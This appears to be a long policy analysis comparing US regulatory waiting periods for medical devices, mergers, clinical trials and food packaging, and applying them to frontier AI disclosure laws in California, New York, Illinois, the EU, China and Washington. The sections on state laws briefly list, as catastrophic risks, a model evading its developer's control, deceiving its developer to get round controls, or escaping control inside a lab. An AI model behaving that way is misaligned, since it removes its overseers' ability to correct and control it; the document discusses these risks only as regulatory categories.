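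Stopping the clock also lets a regulator keep a product off the market without formally refusing it. The FDA found only 143 devices from fiscal year 2025 not equivalent, about 4% of those on which it ruled. But companies withdrew another 229 filings, and the FDA deleted 157 from its system. In all, about one in seven of the filings closed by June 2026 ended without clearance. Some companies probably withdrew for commercial reasons, but others may have been unable to answer the FDA's questions. The refusal rate therefore understates how many devices the review stops.

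### Chains of predicates

Under the 1976 law, a company had to show that its device was equivalent to one sold before that year. As those devices aged, the FDA began to accept chains of equivalence. Device A could enter the market because it was equivalent to B, which the FDA had found equivalent to C, and so on back to a device from before 1976. The 1990 act removed the need to trace the chain, so a company can now compare its product with a model from last year.

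The comparison is only as good as the device at the start of the chain. The FDA never systematically reviewed the safety and effectiveness of individual Class II devices on sale before 1976. It classified devices by type and left the products on the market.

Small losses can also accumulate along a chain of predicates. Suppose an implant's lifespan is 3% shorter than its predicate's, a difference too small for the company's tests to detect. The FDA clears it, and another company uses it as the predicate for an implant whose lifespan is 3% shorter again. After ten such steps, the newest implant lasts only about 74% (0.97^10) as long as the original. Each implant looked acceptable next to its predicate, but nobody compared the newest with the original. The same could happen if a regulator [cleared each AI model by comparing it with the one before](#).

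Mistaken clearances are hard to remove from the system. According to the Institute of Medicine, a clearance binds the FDA as a precedent unless the agency rescinds it or takes the device off the market by other legal means. The 1990 act disqualifies a predicate only if the government removed it from the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded. A device that its maker withdrew voluntarily, even for a dangerous defect, can therefore remain a valid predicate. A company can also choose an older and weaker predicate instead of the best device available, as long as the predicate is lawfully on the market.

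### Evidence on safety, and the case for the pathway

The Institute of Medicine committee examined whether 510(k) protects patients and promotes innovation. It found that, with limited exceptions, clearance does not mean the FDA has evaluated the safety or effectiveness of the new device or its predicate. The FDA had held this view from the start, and the Supreme Court accepted it in *Medtronic v. Lohr* in 1996. The committee also urged the FDA to stop using 510(k) for the 25 types of Class III device still eligible for it in 2011.

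The committee's history of the pathway relies mostly on congressional records. It is strong evidence about what reviewers check, but it does not measure how many patients have been injured by cleared devices. The committee warned that weak monitoring after sale makes these injuries hard to count, since a lack of reported injuries may only mean that nobody is recording them.

Individual failures don't show whether the 510(k) route is less safe either. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (2013) notes that defective artificial hips and pacemakers have caused severe injuries and deaths, and that 510(k) filings usually need no clinical data. But devices that go through full approval can fail too. Recall counts can mislead because the FDA receives about 46 times as many 510(k)s as applications for full approval, so 510(k) devices would dominate a list of recalls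 even if the two routes were equally safe. A fairer study would compare recalls per device on each route and allow for the greater inherent risk of Class III products. To test whether bad predicates matter, it would compare devices based on recalled predicates with similar devices based on sound ones.

Defenders of the pathway can point out that doctors may have used the predicate, the older device used for comparison, for years. The Institute of Medicine accepted that continued clinical use gives at least some confidence in older devices. A light review also lets improvements reach patients sooner. In the 1980s the FDA argued that a strict reading of equivalence would block safer versions of existing products, and Congress wrote the agency's more flexible reading into the 1990 act. In 1997 a House committee complained that burdensome requirements had delayed patients' access to promising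 devices.

Industry writers say the reviews became more demanding than the law's wording suggests. According to MD+DI, many reviews by the mid-1990s amounted to new assessments of safety and efficacy, although the FDA still found 98% of devices equivalent.

The defence is most convincing for small changes to familiar products, where years of use provide evidence. It is weaker where the technology is new or the predicate has a poor record. It also depends on the FDA's ability to catch problems after sale, which the agency's own staff doubted. In a passage that the Institute of Medicine quotes, they wrote that the FDA's postmarket powers "are not sufficient to serve as a substitute for high-quality premarket review".

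### Changes after clearance

A clearance covers the device as the company described it. Under the FDA's regulations, the company must file a new 510(k) before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use, but it can make smaller changes without filing. This works for a thermometer that stays the same for years but is awkward for software that the company expects to retrain and update.

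In 2022, Congress authorised a remedy that the FDA had proposed in 2019, which lets a company include a predetermined change control plan in its filing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the plan describes the changes the company intends to make and how it will assess them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without another filing. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in August 2025.

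The maker of a program that flags possible bleeding on brain scans might plan to retrain it once a year on scans from more hospitals. The plan could fix a set of test scans in advance and allow an update only if the new version misses no more bleeds and raises no more false alarms than the cleared one. If the maker wanted the program to detect tumours as well, it would need a new 510(k).

The FDA in effect reviews a range of future versions once, together with the test each must pass. A similar plan could let a frontier AI developer make routine updates without filing a notice for each one. It would be less useful for a major new version, because the developer may not know in advance what the model will be able to do, and a fixed test would not reveal an ability nobody thought to look for.

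### AI-enabled devices

The Congressional Research Service reported in June 2026 that the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995. Most are for radiology, cardiology or neurology, and most came through 510(k). *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) puts the 510(k) share at 96% of more than 1,200 devices. Annual authorisations of AI-enabled devices rose from 18 in 2016 to 235 in 2024, while the total for all devices stayed roughly level at about 950 a quarter, or 3,800 a year. AI-enabled devices therefore made up about 6% of the total in 2024.

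Kim argues that substantial equivalence is fundamentally unsuited to machine learning, and describes 510(k) as a pathway designed to eliminate requirements for safety testing. That description goes too far, since the FDA can demand clinical data when a device's technology differs from its predicate's. But the objection to substantial equivalence has force, because two programs can share an intended use and a type of neural network and still make very different errors if their makers trained them on different data. Comparing their general design would not reveal this difference.

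A new product's resemblance to an older one has misled software makers before. Kim cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed several patients in the 1980s. Its maker had reused software from an earlier machine without fully checking that it suited the new one.

Kim would consider regulating medical AI as a drug or creating a new FDA centre for it. Others think the existing law is flexible enough because it already lets the FDA exempt types of Class II device from 510(k). Several types of AI radiology device have been under consideration for this exemption.

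The FDA does not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In March 2026 it gave "breakthrough" status to a generative AI application from RecovryAI that patients use directly. This status brings faster development and priority review. Some critics want an entirely new framework that would treat such products more like doctors or nurses than devices.

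## Mergers, clinical trials and food packaging: where silence still lets the filer proceed

Congress stopped letting firms treat a regulator's silence as consent for new drugs, medical devices and new chemicals. But a firm planning a large merger, a clinical trial of an unapproved drug, or a new material for food packaging may still go ahead if the regulator has not objected by the deadline.

### Mergers: a 30-day wait and a second request

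The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ) enforce American merger law. Before 1976, companies often completed mergers before either agency could study them. Even when the government later sued and proved a merger unlawful, courts were often unwilling to split the company up again, according to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (HSR) therefore required companies to wait before completing large deals. The basic threshold for a large deal was $126.4 million in 2025.

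Suppose two software companies agree to merge and both file on 2 March. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the waiting period ends 30 days after the agencies receive both filings, on 1 April. If the agencies do nothing, the companies may then close the deal.

An agency that wants to know more must send a "second request" for further documents and data before the 30 days end. This extends the wait until 30 days after the companies have substantially complied, so most of the delay depends on how fast they can answer. *Merger Filing Update* (Hedge, 2026) cites an FTC estimate that a second request costs $4.3 million on average and adds 7.9 months. A company that considers the request excessive can petition a senior official who has no direct part in the enforcement decision.

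Only a federal district court can extend the wait again, and only if a company has failed substantially to comply.

Companies often give the agencies more time voluntarily. A buyer can withdraw its filing and refile within two business days without paying another fee, which gives the staff another 30 days and may avert a second request. After a second request, companies commonly sign a timing agreement, promising to wait longer than the Act requires before closing. Law360's *DOJ Looks To Streamline Some Merger Reviews* reports that the DOJ introduced a new model agreement in July 2026. The law firm Akin (2026) found that reviews after a second request were getting shorter.

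### Blocking a deal

If the agency still objects when its review ends, it has to sue. It asks a federal court for a preliminary injunction and must persuade the judge that it has a strong case under a law forbidding mergers that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. The FTC has also tried merger cases before its own administrative judges, but Law360's *FTC's Ferguson* reported in September 2026 that the agency was moving to using only federal courts.

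The agencies don't always win when they challenge a merger. In 2025 the FTC challenged Edwards Lifesciences' $945 million purchase of JenaValve, which would have combined the only two companies with ongoing trials of a device for a potentially fatal heart condition. A court granted an injunction and the companies abandoned the deal. The FTC failed to stop the investment firm GTCR from buying Surmodics, a maker of coatings for medical devices, but its lawsuit prompted the defendants to sell part of a competing coatings business.

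Under the U.S. Code, an agency that took no action during the waiting period can still sue at any later time, so a merger can be found unlawful even after the period ends. But by then the companies would already have combined their staff, factories and customers, which is the problem that led Congress to pass the Act.

Few deals receive a second request. Of the 1,944 deals in fiscal year 2025 that could have drawn one, the agencies opened an initial investigation into 9.7% and sent second requests in 41 cases, or 2.1%. Over the past decade the second-request rate has stayed between 1.6% and 3.0%. The rate rises steeply with deal size, and four of the 19 deals worth more than $10 billion received a second request. The agencies took enforcement action against 18 deals in fiscal year 2025, including two that the companies were not required to report. Five of the 18 led to litigation, and in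 the rest the companies settled, restructured the deal or dropped it.

The other 98% of deals still have to wait, unless an agency ends the period early. The agencies granted 861 of 1,133 requests to do so in fiscal year 2020, none of 780 in 2023, and 265 of 911 in 2025. A drafter who wants harmless filings to move quickly should not rely on a discretionary power to release them, because the regulator can stop using it.

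### Penalties for closing early, and a form that did not survive

In 2025, a company that closed a deal too soon or never filed could owe up to $53,088 for each day of violation. The penalty also applies to "gun jumping", in which the buyer takes control before the waiting period ends. The oil companies XCL, Verdun and EP Energy agreed to pay $5.6 million because EP had let the other two run important parts of its business before their $1.4 billion deal closed. The agencies generally don't seek a penalty for a first, inadvertent failure to file if the company corrects it promptly. They received 31 such late filings in fiscal year 2025.

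These are small sums for large companies. The maximum penalty for a full year of violation is about $19.4 million, and the oil companies paid 0.4% of the value of their deal. Repeated violations can bring larger penalties. The DOJ has accused the investment firm KKR of altering and withholding documents in some filings and failing to make others, and puts the maximum penalty at more than $650 million. A frontier AI developer that expected to earn billions from an early release could treat a fine on the HSR scale as a minor cost.

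The agencies have also struggled to get the information they want in the first filing. In February 2025 they introduced a longer form that required more detail about the companies' ownership and the markets they compete in. They argued that the previous form, nearly 50 years old, gave them too little information to screen modern deals in 30 days. On 12 February 2026 a federal district court in Texas struck down the new form. An appeals court temporarily kept the form in force, but on 19 March it refused to do so for the rest of the appeal, and the FTC (2026) went back to the old one. Companies may still use the longer form if they wish.

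The appeal is on hold until 31 December 2026, according to MLex's *Court stays proceedings in US FTC appeal of US Chamber win* (2026). Squire Patton Boggs' *HSR Update* (2026) reports that the FTC told the court it was seriously considering revisions and aimed to publish any proposal by the end of the year. The Act lets the FTC require whatever information is "necessary and appropriate" for judging a deal, but that wording did not prevent the challenge. An AI statute that itself lists the essential test results would give opponents less to challenge.

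### Clinical trials: 30 days unless the FDA imposes a hold

A company normally needs FDA approval before it can ship a new drug. The eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, the government's online text of the regulation, exempts clinical trials from this requirement once an investigational new drug application (IND) is in effect. An IND takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold or allows an earlier start. The trial can therefore begin without explicit FDA approval, but an institutional review board (an ethics committee) must approve it.

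The company does most of its work before it files. The safety studies that support an IND, many of them in animals, typically take 12 to 18 months, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States* (2026). The foundation is a nonprofit that Congress created to support the FDA.

The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives the grounds for holding a Phase 1 trial, the earliest stage of testing in people:

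- Participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
- The investigators lack the training and experience to run the trial.
- The brochure that informs the investigators about the drug is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
- The application does not contain enough information to assess the risks.
- The trial concerns a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, but excludes men or women who could have children because the drug might harm fertility or a fetus.

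For later trials, the FDA can also object if the design is clearly too poor to meet the trial's stated aims.

Unlike the EPA under the 1976 chemicals law, the FDA can therefore object merely because a filing contains too little information.

The FDA tries to resolve a problem with the company before ordering a hold, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. The director of the reviewing division can impose a hold by telephone, and the agency must explain it in writing within 30 days. The company answers each point, and the FDA reviews a complete answer within 30 days. Silence from the FDA no longer lets the company proceed, and the trial may not begin until the FDA has told the company that the hold is over. The FDA can also order a hold on a trial already under way. The company must then stop recruiting, and patients already in the trial normally come off the drug unless the FDA allows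 them to continue for their own safety.

Clinical holds are more common than second requests for mergers. In fiscal year 2013 the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 new INDs and put 125 (8.9%) on hold within the 30 days. More than half of the held INDs became active within a year. The most common reasons for a hold concerned the drug's chemistry and manufacture. The centre's workload has since grown. The FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts* lists 1,960 INDs for 2025, excluding some types.

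Clinical holds at the FDA's drug centre reached a 12-year high of 380 in fiscal year 2022, according to the Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*. Of these, 259 were full holds and 121 partial. The total probably includes holds on trials that had already started, so it doesn't give a rate for new applications. Holds on biological products, which a separate FDA centre reviews, fell in the years before 2024. RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024) reported that an official at that centre partly credited early talks with companies.

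### When a company has permission but no letter

A company whose 30 days have passed may still have trouble starting its trial. In March 2026 the Reagan-Udall Foundation held an invitation-only meeting of drug companies, researchers, patient groups and regulators, with funding from the biotechnology industry's trade association. Participants said that many investors distrust the FDA's silence, especially because the agency sends some companies a letter confirming that the trial is safe to proceed and sends others nothing. Some hospitals and clinics refuse to start without the letter. They have some reason for caution, because the FDA has occasionally sent comments after the 30 days.

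The participants wanted the FDA to send every company a timely confirmation. That would remove the doubt, but the FDA would have to do some of the work it now avoids by staying silent. If customers or insurers of AI developers reacted in the same way, a developer might be legally free to release a model but unable to sell it widely until the regulator wrote back. An automatic receipt stating that the period had ended without an objection would take less work than a letter vouching for the product, though investors might trust it less.

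Fear of a hold also leads companies to send the FDA more data than it needs. The meeting's participants blamed unclear requirements too, and noted that reviewers rarely tell a company to submit less. They proposed calling a hold "notice of additional information requested" if nobody had yet received the drug, because the word "hold" alarms investors. The FDA would keep its power to stop the trial.

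The FDA has proposed a lighter, optional route for some Phase 1 trials. Industry supporters point to Australia, where the company notifies the national regulator, which does not assess the trial data at that point. An ethics committee reviews the science and the ethics instead. Australia can do this because its committees have the staff to judge laboratory and animal results. If the United States copied the scheme closely, the quality of review would depend on whether American ethics committees could do the same.

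### Food packaging: 120 days, for one manufacturer

Chemicals in a can lining or plastic tray can pass into the food. Until the late 1990s, a company that wanted to use a new chemical in packaging generally had to petition the FDA for a regulation allowing it, which could take years. In the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997, Congress replaced most of these petitions with a notification. This moved food packaging towards treating the FDA's silence as consent, an approach Congress had abandoned for medical devices seven years earlier.

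Under section 409(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company that has developed, for example, a new coating for the inside of soup cans sends the FDA a notice identifying the substance and its intended use, along with the data that it believes show the use to be safe. "Safe" means there is a reasonable certainty that the use will cause no harm. The notice takes effect 120 days after the FDA receives it, unless within that time the agency determines that the company has not shown the use to be safe and tells the company so. An objection is a final decision, which the company can challenge in court.

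The company bears the burden of proof, so the FDA can object to inadequate evidence without showing that the coating is dangerous. But if the FDA does not object in time, the company can proceed. The burden of proof and the default outcome are therefore separate choices, although drafters sometimes treat them as one.

The period starts only when the notice is complete, and a company can withdraw a weak notice before the deadline and file again. The FDA can still require a full petition in riskier cases, such as when people would consume a large amount of the substance or when a cancer study the agency has not reviewed is not clearly negative.

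A food-packaging notice that has taken effect covers only the manufacturer named in it. A rival that makes an identical coating has to file its own notice, and its process may leave different impurities. Under the chemicals law, the EPA needs a separate rule to bind other makers. The food-packaging approach would suit AI models because models with similar designs may behave differently.

The FDA publishes a list of effective notices, so a food company can check its supplier without asking for a letter. The agency can also declare a notice no longer effective. In January 2025 it did this for 35 notices covering PFAS used to make paper packaging resist grease. Manufacturers had already stopped selling the substances for that purpose, so the date is little evidence that the process is fast.

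Congress added a safeguard that the other systems lack. The notification programme may operate only in years when Congress appropriates a minimum sum for it, and in other years companies must return to petitions. This prevents Congress from cutting off the money for reviews while the FDA's silence still counts as consent, but it does not guarantee that the agency has enough skilled reviewers.

### The three systems beside chemicals and devices

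The table compares these systems with the two that Congress later changed.

| System | Length | If the regulator stays silent | Who must prove what | How the clock stops or the wait grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers (HSR) | 30 days | Go, though the agencies can sue later | The agency must persuade a court that the merger is probably unlawful | A second request extends the wait until 30 days after the companies comply |
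| Clinical trials (IND) | 30 days | Go; after a hold, stop | The company supplies safety data; the FDA needs a listed ground for a hold, such as missing information | No routine pause; a hold lasts until the FDA lifts it |
| Food-contact substances | 120 days | Go | The company must show that the use is safe | No routine pause; an incomplete notice does not start the clock |
| New chemicals, 1976–2016 | 90 days | Go | The EPA had to show too little information, plus possible risk or substantial production and exposure | The EPA could add up to 90 days for good cause |
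| New chemicals since 2016 | 90 days | Stop | The EPA must make a finding; missing information leads to restrictions | The EPA can add up to 90 days for good cause |
| Devices (510(k)), 1976–1990 | 90 days | Go | The FDA had to find the device not equivalent | The 1976 law provided no pause |
| Devices (510(k)) since 1990 | Goal of 90 FDA days | Stop | The company must show substantial equivalence | A request for more information pauses the count |

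Several features appear to make it workable, in the first three systems, to let filers proceed when the regulator doesn't respond. This is an inference from a handful of cases, and nobody has counted the harmful mergers or packaging materials that passed because reviewers ran out of time.

Merger reviewers and the FDA's drug centre each receive a manageable number of filings, about 2,000 a year, and the food-packaging programme receives roughly a hundred. But the EPA averaged about 1,500 new-chemical submissions a year under the old law, so a modest caseload can't be the whole explanation. Staffing also matters. The FDA has recently lost about 20% of its workforce, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation. That loss could reduce scrutiny of INDs without creating a backlog.

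A quick screening stage lets the merger agencies concentrate on about one deal in ten. The EPA also screened its notices, but the merger agencies have the advantage of being able to demand documents from the companies they select, and those companies may not proceed until they supply the documents.

Reviewers in the three systems also answer fairly narrow questions about competition in particular markets, the safety of volunteers in one trial, or one use of one substance. They can compare each filing with decades of similar cases. A general-purpose AI model has thousands of uses, so a 30-day review would probably need to focus on a few named dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

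A regulator's silence gives the firm only limited freedom. A drug company may test its product on a limited number of people under supervision, but it still needs approval to sell it. The FDA can halt the trial or withdraw a packaging notice, and the merger agencies can sue after a deal has closed. For frontier AI, the closest equivalent would be a limited release that the developer can monitor and reverse. Silence would be a much riskier basis for publishing a model's weights, because the developer could not take them back.

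## What frontier AI developers must already tell governments, and whether any of it makes them wait

No law in the United States or the European Union makes a frontier AI developer wait for a regulator before releasing a model. Developers must publish reports, send officials summaries of their risk assessments and report serious accidents, but officials get no period in which to object. In China, a company cannot in practice open a chatbot to the public until the authorities have accepted its filing.

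### Three state laws on one pattern

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations, as the laboratory staff guide *Frontier AI safety regulations* explains (Kodama and Chen, 2026). Its heavier duties apply to "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern and take effect on 1 January 2027.

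A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, works with outside parties and protects its model weights. In California, these risks include a model helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, committing cyberattacks or violent crimes by itself, or evading its developer's control. The company chooses its own methods, but it must by law follow the framework it publishes.

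Three kinds of event trigger a report.

| Event | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a new or substantially modified model | Transparency report on the company's website, before or at release | Same | Transparency report before release |
| Risk assessment of internal use | Summary to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | Summary to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Regular summaries to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency |
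| Critical safety incident | Report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | Report to the new office within 72 hours | Report to the same agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The transparency report describes the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within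 24 hours.

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill that would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though the company itself would have judged the risk. Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced most of the bill with California's terms. Kodama and Chen wrote in January that New York required more detailed frameworks than California, but after the amendments Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* found the required frameworks and transparency reports identical. The amendments kept New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents and, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the new office's power to make rules. The office might use that power to require earlier or fuller reports. A rule that barred a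 release would be much easier to challenge, because the act doesn't provide for blocking releases.

Officials who read an alarming report have few options under these laws. In California, SB 53 lets the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, according to the statutory text on CounselStack. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The Attorney General can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to report, makes false statements or breaks its own framework. The law doesn't let officials delay a release because the model looks dangerous.

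SB 53 also provides no routine way to check what companies report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The advocacy group's concern is reasonable, because a company's framework may look sound while its staff ignore it. Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). But an annual audit will often come after a model's release, and the law doesn't make the release depend on the audit.

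### A report due on the day of release

SB 53 requires developers to publish the transparency report "either before or concurrently with" deployment, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Suppose a large developer lets its staff use a new model from 1 March 2027 and releases it to customers at 9 a.m. on 1 June. It can wait until that moment to publish the report. If an official then reads the report and finds a serious gap in the biological-weapons tests, customers will already be using the model. If the developer has also published the weights, thousands of people may have copied them within hours.

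Short accounts of these laws often leave out the word "concurrently" and describe the reports as due before deployment, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* does for New York and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) does for Illinois. The difference gives a drafter little to rely on, because if the law gives no number of days, a company can comply with "before" by publishing one minute ahead of deployment.

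The summary of risks from internal use is the one routine state report that could reach officials before a release. In this example, a summary due at the end of March would arrive two months before the release, but one due at the end of June would arrive a month after it. California also lets the developer specify a different reasonable schedule. The summary covers the dangers of the company's own use, such as a model escaping control inside the laboratory, so it need not cover what customers could do with the model. But it already gives a state agency confidential information about unreleased models, and a legislature could build on it by requiring a fuller version 30 days before release.

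### The European Union: early notice and later powers

The European Commission hears about a model much sooner. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the systemic-risk threshold, usually 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will. The notice can therefore be due months before release, while the model is still in training.

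This notice contains little information about danger. It must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, and the developer may argue that the model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. The Commission can reject that argument, and it can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if nobody has submitted a notice. The developer doesn't have to stop training or postpone the release while the Commission reads the notice.

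Developers provide fuller evidence later, under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains the act's duties in more detail. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. They commit to giving the Commission's AI Office a model report on the model's risks and the company's safeguards by the time they put the model on the European market. In some cases they can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. Companies that have not signed, such as Meta, must show by other means that they comply with the act.

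The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which Kodama and Chen list:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The code does slow releases a little by recommending that evaluators have at least 20 business days with a model before release. Signatories should normally involve independent outside evaluators, but they don't need to for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The evaluators can't object on the government's behalf. The code also allows signatories to go ahead only if they themselves judge the systemic risks acceptable, which could delay a dangerous model indefinitely.

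The Commission's powers are the strongest argument against the claim that EU law imposes no wait. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Under Article 93, where "necessary and appropriate", it can request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although this is called a request, a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

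This power lets the Commission order a stop but does not make developers wait, so a release is lawful until the Commission acts. The wording on restricting availability might let the Commission act against a planned release, but it would probably need evidence from documents or tests first, and the most useful document may not arrive until release day.

The EU therefore has most of the parts of a notify-and-wait rule, but they come in the wrong order. The Commission receives an early notice that contains little information, then a detailed report when the model is released, and it can object at any time after that. If the AI Act required the detailed report 30 days before release and barred release until the 30 days had passed, the Commission could use its existing powers before the model reached the public.

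### China's filing, which works like a permit

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. Article 17 applies to public services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which covers most general chatbots. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

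On paper, the algorithm filing looks like registration after launch. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which Article 17 refers to, give a provider ten working days from launch to file. The regulator then has 30 working days to register a complete filing or explain why it will not.

In practice the authorities run a separate filing process for generative AI, which a provider must complete before opening its service to the public. The provider tests its model and submits the results to the provincial branch of the regulator, which can run its own tests before passing the case to the national office. Baidu, for example, introduced its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until 31 August, after receiving approval.

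The tests have numerical pass marks. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a provider had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse. It also had to answer nearly all of a set of harmless questions, so a provider could not pass by making the model refuse everything. The content rules cover political speech, discrimination, commercial violations and other harms, so regulators learn little from a pass about whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

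A Chinese provider that gets no response must keep waiting, so the filing is closer to licensing than to notify-and-wait, despite its name. The requirement also comes late in a model's life, because the Measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a model and use it internally without this filing.

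### Voluntary reviews in Washington

Until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, the 2023 executive order made developers of the largest models report their training and safety tests.

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, asks for access to models instead. It told agencies to develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days.

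The order's 30 days come before a developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who may have it for some time before the public does. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that gave agencies access for two days would still be within the order's terms. News accounts, such as *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), usually describe the period less precisely as 30 days before release.

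The government cannot use this process to refuse a release. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Preclearance could easily include a fixed wait with a power to object, so that wording would rule out a compulsory notify-and-wait scheme under the order as well as full licensing. The order doesn't prevent Congress from creating such a scheme.

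Outsiders can't easily judge how well the reviews work. The NSA's test is classified, access to models comes with nondisclosure terms, and the order doesn't require agencies to publish which models they examined or what they found. In July, before the framework was due, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified three ways the process could miss a danger: major developers might not take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. It also noted that the order relies on existing funds and doesn't make clear who will do some of the technical work.

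The same analysis mentions a much stronger intervention, in which the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. So the government was prepared to stop a model while describing its reviews as voluntary. A company deciding whether to volunteer its next model would have to consider that officials might use what they learned to require another suspension. That risk could make companies cooperate, or make them more guarded about what they show.

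On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk signed an accord with Trump at the White House. They promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports, according to the Associated Press (AP) article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The steps AP describes don't include advance notice to the government, and some repeat what the companies already did or had promised.

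Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi's *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026). He also said that a committee of about ten people would watch over the effort. According to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026), he announced the force in early October, with Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its leader and the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members. A group that senior could press a company to delay a release, but the accord gives it no legal power to require a delay. The text leaves room for later legislation with the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

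### Why legislators stopped short of a wait

California's stated aim was to learn more before regulating further. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may lock in bad policy and late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 responds by making companies disclose what they know, so that later laws can rest on better evidence. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which proposed to "trust but verify". The need for better evidence is a good reason to start with reporting, but a weaker reason never to go further. A waiting period would also produce evidence, since companies would have to show their test results while officials could still ask questions.

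In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than its successor, SB 53. While SB 53 awaited his signature, Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* reported that analysts thought it had a better chance because it replaced detailed engineering requirements with disclosure. Newsom signed it and said it "does a little, not enough". In New York, Governor Hochul objected that the original RAISE bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Neither SB 1047 nor the original RAISE bill contained a notify-and-wait rule, so the governors weren't rejecting one, but their decisions suggest that legislators who wanted a signature had reason to stay close to disclosure.

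Trump was due to sign a version of the June federal order on 21 May but pulled back, concerned that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, as Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) recounts. Mitchell notes reports that he changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows 30. Companies bargained hard over the length of a review they could decline, so they would presumably fight a compulsory one harder.

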